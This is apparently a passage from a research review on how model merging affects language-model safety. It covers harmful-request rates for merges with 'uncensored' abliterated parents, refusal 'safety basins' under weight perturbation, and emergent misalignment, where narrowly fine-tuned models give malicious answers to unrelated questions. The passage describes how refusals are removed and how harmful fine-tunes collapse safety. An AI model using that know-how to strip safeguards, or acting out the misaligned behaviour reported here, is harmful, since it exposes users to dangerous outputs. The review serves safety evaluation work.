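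*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also argues that any merge of a base model and its chat version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". The ToxiGen results for these two models are consistent with that, but weight averaging does not guarantee it, since the seven-parent public merge was less safe than all of its parents.

### A grid with known mixing weights

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, avoided most of these problems by fixing the mixing weights in advance and starting every parent from the same chat model. They merged each of three chat models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (version 0.3), with two fine-tunes of itself. One was a mathematics model, which they made by training a small LoRA adapter on worked problems. The other was a public "uncensored" model made by abliteration, which finds the direction in a network's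 internal activity that carries refusal and edits the weights to remove it. Using four merging rules and five mixing weights, they produced 120 merges.

Each merge answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. An answer counted as harmful only if both HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3 labelled it harmful. This method matched Ma and colleagues' hand labels on 84 of 100 answers. The table shows the harmful-response rates for merges with the uncensored model, averaged over the four merging rules. At a mixing weight of 1, the merge is essentially the uncensored model, so inherited shares can be calculated.

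| Uncensored model's mixing weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5% | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.2% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Inherited share | 0 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 19.4% | 24.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% | 53.6% |
| Inherited share | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
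| Inherited share | 0 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |

The harmful-response rate rises at every step in all three models, with no sudden jump at a small mixing weight. In Llama, the share is always well below the mixing weight, so the unsafe behaviour is diluted. In Qwen, the share starts a little below the mixing weight and ends above it. Mistral's shares are less reliable because its parents are only 16 points apart, and a rate measured on 400 requests can easily be off by four or five points.

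Averaging the parents' log-odds predicts these curves fairly well. For Mistral, every predicted intermediate rate is within about two points of the measured one. For Qwen, the predictions are 26%, 34%, 42% and 52%, and the measured rates were 26%, 33%, 47% and 58%. For Llama, the predictions are 22%, 29%, 37% and 45%, all three to six points too high. However, a straight line between the parents' rates fits about as well, so these results barely favor log-odds. The two predictions differ by less than three points everywhere in this grid, and they would differ clearly only with a much safer parent, such as one that answers 1% of harmful requests. The grid also reports overall rates, while the log-odds formula applies to one request at a time.

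Ma and colleagues found that the four merging rules agreed to within 3.5 points, and they conclude that the task vector matters and the merging algorithm doesn't. That conclusion is too broad because each merge adds a single task vector to its own base model. With this design, TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve, and linear interpolation and task arithmetic reduce to the same formula. The reported rates for those two rules still differ by up to 2.6 points, which gives an idea of the noise. The rules could give quite different results when several experts' changes conflict.

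The merges were still capable models. At a mixing weight of 0.6, the merge of Qwen with its uncensored version solved 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the same share as Qwen alone.

### Other uncensored parents

Abliterated models have had their refusals removed by editing, whereas other uncensored models learn to comply through further training. Ma and colleagues merged Qwen2.5 7B with Orion, which its developer had trained on examples and preferences that favour compliance. Orion answered 63% of the harmful requests, and a merge that gave it a weight of 0.6 answered 47%. The abliterated parent from the main grid answered about 61%, and the matching merge answered 46%. The inherited shares are about 0.63 and 0.65, so on this test it made little difference whether the parent had lost its refusals through editing or through training.

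A third parent, Josiefied v2, had a much stronger effect. This model, another abliterated Qwen, answered 68% of the requests alone and 62% in a merge at the same weight, an inherited share of 0.88. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the parent's strength, though Josiefied v2 was only five points less safe than Orion and its merge was 15 points less safe than Orion's. The parents' scores and the mixing weight were not enough to predict the merge's safety.

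### How safe the other parent is

Merging in the mathematics model lowered the harmful-response rates of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at every mixing weight, but raised Mistral 7B's from 48% to 65%, slightly more than the uncensored model did. Ma and colleagues also merged three other chat models with a mathematics model and an uncensored one at a mixing weight of 0.6. The table orders all six by their own harmful-response rates and shows task-arithmetic results for the three from the main grid.

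| Chat model | Alone | With mathematics model | With uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 8% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 10% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 65% | 59% |

Safer chat models mostly produced safer merges with the uncensored parent. Gemma's merge was the safest and Mistral's the least safe. The order is almost reversed for relative increases, since harmful answers became seven times as common for Gemma but rose by less than a quarter for Mistral. A safe partner therefore keeps the merge's rate of harmful answers low but doesn't prevent a large relative increase. This comparison is rough because the uncensored models differ between bases, and Ma and colleagues don't give separate scores for the uncensored Gemma, Phi and larger Qwen models.

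The apparent safety gain from mathematics on Llama and the smaller Qwen is mostly an artefact of the scoring. Some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, and the two classifiers often marked the answers as harmful. Ma and colleagues rechecked a sample of these answers from the base and mathematics models with HarmBench's official test, which looks for word-for-word copying. It flagged none of them, while the classifiers had flagged 21%. The drop in flagged copyright answers therefore doesn't show that the mathematics merges are better at refusing dangerous requests.

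Ma and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well aligned the models were before merging. They say that strongly aligned models stay safe after a harmless merge, while weakly aligned models become less safe after any merge. Their only evidence for the claim about weakly aligned models is Mistral 7B. Their results also include an exception to the claim about strongly aligned models. Qwen2.5 14B started out safer than the 7B version, but its rate still rose from 8% to 14% when they merged it with a model fine-tuned on mathematics. The type of harmless training also matters. Merging Qwen2.5 7B with a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised its rate from 20% to 28%.

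On Mistral, much of the unsafe behaviour was already present in the parent, a mathematics fine-tune that answered 65% of the harmful requests despite its harmless training data. A safety test before merging would have caught this. At a mixing weight of 0.4, the merge answered 61% of the requests, an inherited share of 0.79, and at 0.6 the share was 0.99. This is the clearest case of dominance in the grid.

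Of the pairs from Hammoud and colleagues, the one that lost more of its safety also had a Mistral chat model as its safe parent. That model, version 0.2, gave 91.5% safe answers on BeaverTails, while version 0.3 gave only about 52% on HarmBench under Ma and colleagues' rules. The requests and judges differ, so the two figures are weak evidence of how the versions compare, but they do show that a parent can look safe on one set of plain requests and weak on another. Ma and colleagues found an even larger gap when they attacked some of their merges with adversarial prompts.

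### Reasoning models merged with chat models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, are attractive parents because training them is expensive. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged Qwen2.5 chat models that had received extra safety training with DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which were trained on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives harmful-response rates on HarmBench and, in brackets, accuracy on GSM8K.

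| Model | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained chat model | 8% (69%) | 6% (76%) |
| Reasoning model | 46% (87%) | 21% (86%) |
| Linear merge | 31% (50%) | 10% (51%) |
| Task arithmetic | 40% (62%) | 9% (82%) |
| TIES | 2% (1%) | 56% (80%) |
| DARE | 0% (1%) | 3% (65%) |

At 7B, the linear merge has an inherited share of 0.61 and the task arithmetic merge 0.84. At 14B, the shares fall to 0.27 and 0.20. The 7B merges also lost a good deal of ability, scoring lower in mathematics than either parent, so their loss of safety may be part of general damage. The TIES and DARE merges at 7B produced mostly incoherent text, which the harmfulness classifier didn't flag. Yang and colleagues point out that these merges' near-perfect safety scores are therefore meaningless.

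The 7B merges look worse on a second test, which grades answers for harmfulness (lower is safer). The parents score 1.18 and 1.91, the higher score being the reasoning model's. The linear merge scores 2.08 and the task arithmetic merge 2.31, so both appear less safe than either parent. The size of that difference is doubtful, because *ReasonAny* gives two scores, 1.19 and 0.84, for what appears to be the same merge made with the paper's own method. That gap of 0.35 is larger than the 0.17 between the linear merge and the reasoning model, and nearly as large as the 0.40 for task arithmetic.

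The paper's own method takes only 5% of the weight changes from each parent. It picks those to which the safety model is most sensitive on safety data and those to which the reasoning model is least sensitive on reasoning data, and discards any overlap. At 7B, the merge answered 8% of the HarmBench requests, as few as the safe parent, and scored 86% on GSM8K. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that selects safety weights, the harmful-response rate rose to 18%. At least on this test, a merge can keep most of a reasoning model's mathematical skill without its higher rate of harmful answers.

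The 14B TIES merge answered 56% of the harmful requests, although its parents answered only 6% and 21%, and it was still good at mathematics. The merge settings may explain this. Yang and colleagues built their merges on the raw pretrained Qwen model, and they list a mixing weight of 0.3 and a dropout rate of 0.9 for both TIES and DARE. If TIES kept only the largest tenth of each parent's changes and then multiplied them by 0.3, the merge lost most of the safety training. DARE rescales the changes it keeps to make up for those it drops, and its merge answered only 3% of the requests. On this reading, the unsafe behaviour came from the pretrained model rather than from either parent. A harmful-response rate for the raw 14B model would test this, but *ReasonAny* doesn't report one.

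## Safety on the straight line between two models

Ma and colleagues tested only four merges between each pair of parents, so a sudden loss of safety between two of their mixing weights would look like a gradual decline. Testing more points on the line can show whether safety falls steadily or holds and then drops suddenly.

### Drawing the curve

To draw a safety curve, researchers take a safe model A and another model B, compute merges at about 20 evenly spaced mixing weights, give every merge the same harmful requests, and plot the harmful-response rate $R$:

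$$f(\lambda) = R\big(\theta_A + \lambda(\theta_B - \theta_A)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is B's mixing weight. The method also works with a single model if a random direction replaces $\theta_B - \theta_A$. This version shows how much arbitrary change the model's refusals can withstand.

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew both kinds of curve, with 20 steps on each axis. They used the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and always took the model's most probable next token. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. For random directions, they scaled the random numbers in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a value of 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights.

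This test is easy to run but coarse. With 80 requests, each answer changes the score by 1.25 percentage points, and a model that gives no harmful answers could still have a true rate of 3%. Keyword scoring also makes mistakes. When Peng and colleagues gave the pretrained Llama 2 7B its chat version's prompt format, it sometimes repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, and the keyword detector scored this as a refusal.

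### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct (version 0.2) and Vicuna 7B (version 1.5). In all four, small random changes to the weights barely changed the harmful-response rate, but beyond a certain distance the rate rose abruptly. They named the flat region around an aligned model its "safety basin". They found the same shape with Llama Guard 2 as the judge and with a second set of requests. The basin was wider in the 13B version of Llama 2 than in the 7B version.

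The sharp rise in measured harm at the edge of the basin reflects a real loss of refusals, but the high scores at the far ends of the curve come from a broken model. At −0.25 along one random direction, Llama 2 7B solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly and also gave fluent advice on spreading computer viruses. At +0.25 it still refused to give that advice, so the basin need not be symmetrical. At −0.5 and +0.5 it produced gibberish, which keyword scoring counts as harmful because it contains no refusal.

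Capability seemed to behave differently from safety. On three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 2's accuracy changed gradually, and on two it was slightly higher a short distance from the original weights. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

That conclusion hasn't held up. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, say the contrast arose because the earlier capability curves used the probabilities the model gave to the answers, which change smoothly. When they had newer models write out answers and marked each one right or wrong, they found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too. With random noise added to Qwen2.5 7B, its safety score stayed perfect up to a noise level of 0.001 (the standard deviation of the change to each weight). Its mathematics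 and general-knowledge scores didn't change up to 0.0015. Coding accuracy fell from 88% to 74% at 0.004 and reached zero at 0.006.

### VISAGE and the fine-tuning test

Peng and colleagues turned the basin into a score called VISAGE, which is the average safety margin around a model:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim \mathcal{U}(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[R_{\max} - R(\alpha)\big], \qquad R(\alpha) < R_{\max}$$

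The score is 100% minus the harmful-response rate, averaged over points picked at random between −0.5 and 0.5 along a random direction, and then over three such directions. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 85.3, which corresponds to an average harmful-response rate of about 15% at the points counted.

Read literally, the condition on the right excludes every point where the model answers all the harmful requests. A basin with vertical walls would then score 100 however narrow it was, so VISAGE measures a basin's depth much better than its width, though width is more useful for merging. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

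The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 scored 74 with its default prompt, 21 with none, and 86 with Llama 2's safety-focused prompt. A developer who plots the curve with one system prompt and releases the merge with another will know little about where the safe region ends.

Peng and colleagues tested VISAGE's predictions by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 answered 0.2% of the harmful requests. That figure must come from the full set of 520 requests, since a single answer in the smaller set of 80 would be more than 1%. After fine-tuning on 10 examples, Llama 2 answered 85.2% of the full set and 90% of the smaller one. Vicuna, which has the lower VISAGE score, went from 2.5% to 89.2% on the full set. Vicuna answered more requests after fine-tuning, as predicted,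 but two models and a gap of four points are weak evidence.

Llama 2 fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples together with 100 safe ones still answered only 0.2% of the requests, whereas fine-tuning on the same harmful examples alone raised this to 95.4%. On a plot of the weights, training on the harmful examples alone moved the model out of the basin over five passes through the data, while the mixed training left it inside. The parent itself therefore has to be tested, because knowing that its training data included harmful examples is not enough to predict the curve.

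### Why random directions look safe

Refusals can survive random weight changes across a wide basin and still fail after harmful fine-tuning, because a random direction has almost nothing in common with any particular fine-tune. For a model with $n$ weights, Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine similarity between two random directions as $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A random change would have to be about 100,000 times as long as a harmful fine-tune to move the model equally far in the harmful direction. Measurements along random directions therefore barely test the harmful one, so the width of a basin can't be used to estimate how much of an unsafe parent a merge can tolerate.

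Chen and colleagues compared several directions on three newer models: the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and an 8B Mistral model from October 2024. Random directions gave basins in all three. Mistral's safety basin was clearly smaller than its general-knowledge basin, while the two basins were about the same size in the other models. This fits the larger losses of safety in Mistral merges, though those merges used different Mistral models. Chen and colleagues then searched for the worst possible direction, and along it every skill collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

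Real fine-tunes fell between these extremes. The curves for Qwen2.5 7B pointed towards three different models:

- Towards Qwen's own later version for very long texts, safety behaved much as it did in a random direction, with a flat region and then a collapse.
- Towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, the general instruction set, the flat region was narrower and the fall was steeper.
- Towards a version trained for only ten steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

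Merging with the last of these models would be the dangerous case, because no ordinary benchmark would reveal the damage. Chen and colleagues report that the harmful training quickly taught the model to open its answers with "Sure, here is". Both the harmful training examples and the safety test came from AdvBench, so safety may collapse faster or slower on other requests. They rescaled each direction to the length of the random noise, so a point $\alpha$ on their horizontal axis corresponds to a mixing weight of $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the fine-tune's root-mean-square change per weight.

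*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about safer fine-tuning, describes the same unevenness as a "narrow safety basin". It uses the difference in weights between the aligned and unaligned versions of Llama 2 7B as an alignment direction. The model stayed safe when its weights moved a long way along this direction, but only when they moved a short way towards harmful fine-tunes. The directions towards these fine-tunes were nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. Harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply undo the original safety training, and merging the chat model with a harmful fine-tune moves it in quite a different direction from merging it with the pretrained base.

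*AsFT* also treats every direction at right angles to the alignment direction as potentially harmful. This can't be right as a general rule, because random directions are also nearly at right angles to it and mostly preserve safety. *AsFT* reports a larger similarity to the alignment direction, 0.0085, for random directions and emphasizes the difference. But 0.0085 is hundreds of times what chance should give in seven billion dimensions, so it's hard to know what the comparison means.

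### Does a basin guarantee anything?

Chen and colleagues also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any change to the weights, in any direction. The proof concerns a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to its weights. A merge at mixing weight $\lambda$ lies at a distance $\lambda\|\theta_B - \theta_A\|$ from its safe parent, so their theorem gives

$$S_{\text{merge}} \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S_A) - \frac{\lambda\,\|\theta_B - \theta_A\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

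where $S_A$ and $S_{\text{merge}}$ are the safe-answer rates of the noisy models and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Their example for Qwen2.5 7B uses $\sigma = 0.003$ and a rate of 90%, so the guarantee drops to 50% once the merge is 0.0038 away from the safe parent. This distance is the length of the whole change. Spread over seven billion weights, it allows an average change of about 0.00000005 per weight, while fine-tuning typically changes a single weight by 0.002. The theorem is correct, but it provides no useful guarantee for a merge of two real fine-tunes.

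Larger size may help preserve safety in practice. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had barely any basin, and the 32B model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. But these widths were measured along random directions, so they don't show whether larger models also stay safe with a larger share of a harmful parent merged in.

### Between two safety-trained models

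The line between two safety-trained parents might still pass through an unsafe region. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for such a region in tiny models of about three million parameters. The models learned an artificial language in which some combinations of task and object counted as unsafe and called for a blank output. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on the right responses; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses; and unlearning, which also pushes the model away from the bad response.

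There was no barrier on the lines between the models trained with supervised training, DPO and unlearning. Performance on safe inputs held up, and the success rate of jailbreaks (inputs built to get around the safety training) fell gradually from the weaker method towards the stronger one. Jailbreaks that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one worked 88% of the time after supervised training, 32% after DPO and 27% after unlearning. On plain unsafe inputs, all three models gave the blank output more than 99% of the time, so a curve drawn from those inputs alone would probably not have shown the decline.

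The models are far too small to show what happens in a chat model. Jain and colleagues also followed the line from the pretrained Llama 2 7B to its chat version, and found that the internal activity for safe and unsafe requests moved steadily further apart along it. They didn't report refusal rates for that line. Peng and colleagues did, and found that the rates stayed flat near the chat model when they used its own prompt format.

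### From a chat model back to its base

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* has the most detailed numbers for a line of this kind. The paper mixes some of the pretrained base back into chat models to try to make them less overconfident. The table shows the base model's mixing weight, then three scores for Gemma 3 12B and two for Qwen2.5 7B. Higher ToxiGen scores are safer, and lower WMDP scores mean less hazardous knowledge. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and its row shows merges made with SLERP, the paper's main merging rule.

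| Base model's mixing weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ToxiGen | 86.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemma, IFEval | 77.1 | 76.2 | 67.1 | 55.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma, WMDP | 56.4 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen, ToxiGen | 82.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
| Qwen, WMDP | 58.4 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

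Mixing 10% of the base model into Gemma's chat model lowers its ToxiGen score by 28 points, an inherited share of 0.65. In Qwen, the share at 10% is 1.10. By this measure, the base is strongly dominant. The merged Gemma model still follows instructions almost as well as the chat model.

In both families, the drop falls between the chat model and the first merge, so its exact position and steepness are unknown. A difference in prompt format between the chat models and the merges could also produce a similar drop. Gemma's base model and the merges containing 70% to 90% of it all score exactly 43.2, which suggests that the test no longer distinguishes between models near the base model. Neither test presents a harmful request and checks for a refusal. The difference between this early drop and the flat curve that Peng and colleagues found near Llama 2 Chat may therefore come from the tests as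 much as from the models.

### The base model as a safety floor

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* calls the pretrained base model a "Safety Floor". It argues that a merge of the base with its chat version lies between the two, so the merge can't be less safe than the base, which anyone can already download.

The ToxiGen curves fit this only roughly. All nine Qwen merges score between 57.8 and 59.3, below the base's 60.3. The WMDP scores also break the rule. Most of the Qwen merges and every Gemma merge show more hazardous knowledge than either parent, with the Gemma merges exceeding the chat model by up to 2.4 points. These excesses are small and some may be noise, but any real excess would contradict the claim that merges are "inherently" at least as safe as the base.

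The bigger problem is that a pretrained model is a poor assistant. It often fails to carry out a harmful request because it doesn't treat the request as an instruction, and the tests in the sweep don't capture this. Merging can restore the skill before it restores the refusals. Suppose a useful harmful answer requires two things, that the model doesn't refuse and that it carries out the request competently. These figures are invented, and the merge's values come from averaging the parents' log-odds for each step:

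| | Doesn't refuse | Carries it out | Useful harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| Chat model | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Equal merge | 50% | 69% | 34% |

The merge is more dangerous than either parent, even though each of its two abilities lies between theirs. This matters in practice because Gemma's IFEval score rises from 19 for the base model to 76 for the merge containing 10% of the base model, while the ToxiGen score recovers only about a third of the way.

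A weaker version of the argument still holds. A skilled attacker who can download the base model can also fine-tune it to answer harmful requests, so publishing the merge may add little to what that attacker can already do. This argument covers only the extra risk from releasing the weights, not the risk to ordinary users of a product built on the merge, and it doesn't apply when the base is private. The paper recommends thorough safety testing of any merge before deployment.

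### Reading a mixing weight off the curve

If the log-odds of compliance change linearly with the mixing weight, the compliance curve can be flat, gradual or a step. It is flat if the second parent has kept its refusals. For example, if that parent has log-odds of −4 on every request and the safe parent has −10, no merge of the two complies more than 2% of the time. If the second parent has lost its refusals, the curve is a step when all the requests switch to compliance at about the same mixing weight, and gradual when they don't. The harmful training of Qwen2.5 7B taught the model one compliant opening for everything, which is likely to produce a step. The uncensored parents that Ma and colleagues tested produced gradual curves.

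When the harmful-response rate rises gradually with the uncensored parent's mixing weight, there is no clear cutoff between safe and unsafe weights, so the developer has to decide how much harm to accept. For Llama 3.1 8B and its uncensored version, a developer who accepts a rate up to five percentage points above the chat model's could give the uncensored parent a weight of about 0.3. With 400 requests, the error on each measured rate is also about five points, so a careful developer would choose a lower weight.

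An abrupt change in safety along the line calls for a wide margin, because testing locates the change only to within one grid interval, and a different system prompt or set of requests can move it. Over-refusal can also change abruptly. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers added a refusal direction, the difference between two sets of fine-tuned weights, to Gemma 3 4B. Raising its strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increased refusals of harmless health questions from 4% to 40%, and none of the strengths they tried gave a good balance. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which adds a safety correction to a damaged Llama 2 model, reports a usable range of strengths from about 1.0 to 1.2, with too little effect below it and too many refusals above.

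Flat curves are the easiest to misread, because a model that always takes its most probable next word can go from log-odds of complying of −5 to −0.1 without changing any answers. At −0.1, a user who samples answers at random would already get harmful ones nearly half the time, and the next small increase in the mixing weight flips many answers at once. Chen and colleagues argue that basins are more than this threshold effect, because the wording of answers changes inside them while the answers stay correct, but they also found smooth curves when they scored probabilities. Recording the probability of a refusal at each mixing weight takes little extra work and would show how close the model is to complying.

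Developers often choose the weight by capability alone. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) blends a model with a version trained to resist attacks, and uses the largest weight up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within 0.05 of the original's. This is sensible when the second parent is the safer one, but a similar rule can fail badly when it is less safe. The Gemma merge with 10% of the base would pass, because it scores higher than the chat model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and within a point of the chat model on IFEval. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* recommends an even split as a default because it works well for accuracy and calibration, but at that weight the Gemma merge has lost almost all of the chat model's advantage over the base on ToxiGen.

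## Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning after merging

The unsafe parents in the merges above answered harmful requests. Other unsafe parents give malicious answers to harmless questions after fine-tuning on bad examples from a single field. When researchers merged such models with benign ones, this broad misalignment disappeared much faster than the misaligned parent's share of the weights would suggest. Most of it survived when both parents were misaligned.

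### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points to the control experiment that makes this surprising. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content.

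Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions asked. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The eight questions have since become the standard test.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can cause more broad misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this result for GPT-4o in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The amount of misalignment was about the same in each field, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Turner and colleagues made small misaligned models by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and released them as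 LoRA adapters for other researchers to study.

Narrow fine-tuning often does not cause broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They did this twice per model, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies both times. Fine-tuning on bad advice can cause broad misalignment in much smaller models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters separately on the medical, financial and sports data, and the three resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% to 35% of the time.

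It is also unclear whether larger models are more susceptible in general. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model changed the most, and the larger Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed.

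### The merging experiment

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, ran the main experiment on how merging affects emergent misalignment. They used four of the released adapters, one for bad medical advice and one for risky financial advice on each of two chat models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They merged each adapter's weight changes with those of a partner adapter by linear interpolation, where $\lambda$ is the partner's mixing weight.

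Merging adds the merged changes to the full original chat model. A merge with a benign partner therefore shrinks the harmful changes without removing any of the chat model's safety training, unlike the merges with OpenBioLLM and MAmmoTH.

Some adapters change a model more than others, so 10% of an adapter with large changes can outweigh 90% of one with small changes. To make $\lambda$ comparable between partners, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled each partner to match the misaligned adapter's norm (the overall size of its changes) in every part of the network.

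Zhou and Rodolà measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as what to do when bored or how to make a quick buck. To measure narrow misalignment, they adapted the same eight questions to the adapter's field, as in "I'm a financial advisor. How do I make a quick buck?" The medical versions came with the released models. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial versions themselves, so they regard the medical results as stronger evidence, although they wrote the questions before generating any answers.

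Keeping the wording almost the same makes the two scores easier to compare, but the narrow score then doesn't directly measure what the adapter learned in training, which was to give bad advice to people who ask for it. A merged model could do well on these questions and still tell a patient to take the wrong dose.

A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. A second model from a different developer rated 621 of the answers and largely agreed with the first (κ = 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One human rater agreed with the first model on 90% of 62 answers.

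The original chat models scored zero on both sets of questions, so retention is a fair measure here.

### One misaligned parent or two

The table shows how much broad misalignment the merged models retained. If only one parent was misaligned, 100% means that parent's rate. If both parents were misaligned, 100% means the average of their rates, weighted by their shares in the merge.

| Partner's mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
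|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 84% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 51% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 30% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Although one parent had learned bad medical advice and the other risky financial advice, merges of the two misaligned models kept 83% to 96% of their broad misalignment at every mixing weight. The variation along these rows is probably noise. Each figure is based on about 480 answers, so if the true misalignment rate were 25%, sampling error alone could move retention by about 15 points in either direction.

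Merging with a benign partner at equal weights left only about 1% of the broad misalignment, whereas inheritance in proportion to weight would leave 50%. Even at a mixing weight of 0.25, the benign partner removed about half of the misalignment on Qwen and 70% on Llama.

Harmful compliance persisted much more in Ma and colleagues' merges of uncensored models. An uncensored Qwen2.5 7B with 40% of the weight still had an inherited share of 0.32 on harmful requests, while a misaligned adapter with 40% of the weight left no measurable broad misalignment. The tests differ, but averaging log-odds predicts this kind of contrast. Ma and colleagues' chat models already answered 17% to 48% of the harmful requests, whereas a chat model almost never gives malicious answers to harmless questions, so it lowers the merged model's rate of such answers much more.

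The formula predicts the shape of the decline less well. Suppose the misaligned parent gives a bad answer 20% of the time on every question, and the partner's log-odds are low enough to leave 1% retention at equal weights. The formula then predicts 11% retention at a partner weight of 0.25, but the measured figures were 51% and 30%. Broad misalignment fell less than predicted at a small partner weight and then fell faster. The formula could still be right if most of the bad answers came from a few questions that the misaligned parent almost always answers badly.

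### Why two misaligned parents sustain each other

Two models that learned different bad lessons could preserve each other's broad misalignment if both lessons changed the model in the same way. Suppose the misaligned adapter pushes the network's internal activity towards malicious answers with strength $a$, and its partner pushes in the same direction with strength $b$. To a first approximation, the merge pushes with strength

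$$(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,b$$

The push stays at full strength at any mixing weight if $b$ is about equal to $a$, but shrinks to $(1-\lambda)a$ if the partner is benign and $b$ is zero. In the benign rows of the table, a push only 10% weaker came with a loss of more than a fifth of the broad misalignment, which suggests that the behaviour is sensitive to the strength of the push. The two misaligned adapters kept 92% to 95% of their broad misalignment at equal weights, so by this rough estimate their combined push was only a few per cent weaker than their average.

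In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found direct evidence of a common direction. They recorded the internal activity of a misaligned Qwen2.5 14B model during its aligned and misaligned answers and took the average difference between the two as the direction. When they removed a medical model's direction from the activity of a sports model, the sports model's misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. Nadaf compared directions from separately trained adapters that Turner and colleagues had released for the same Qwen model and measured a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance.

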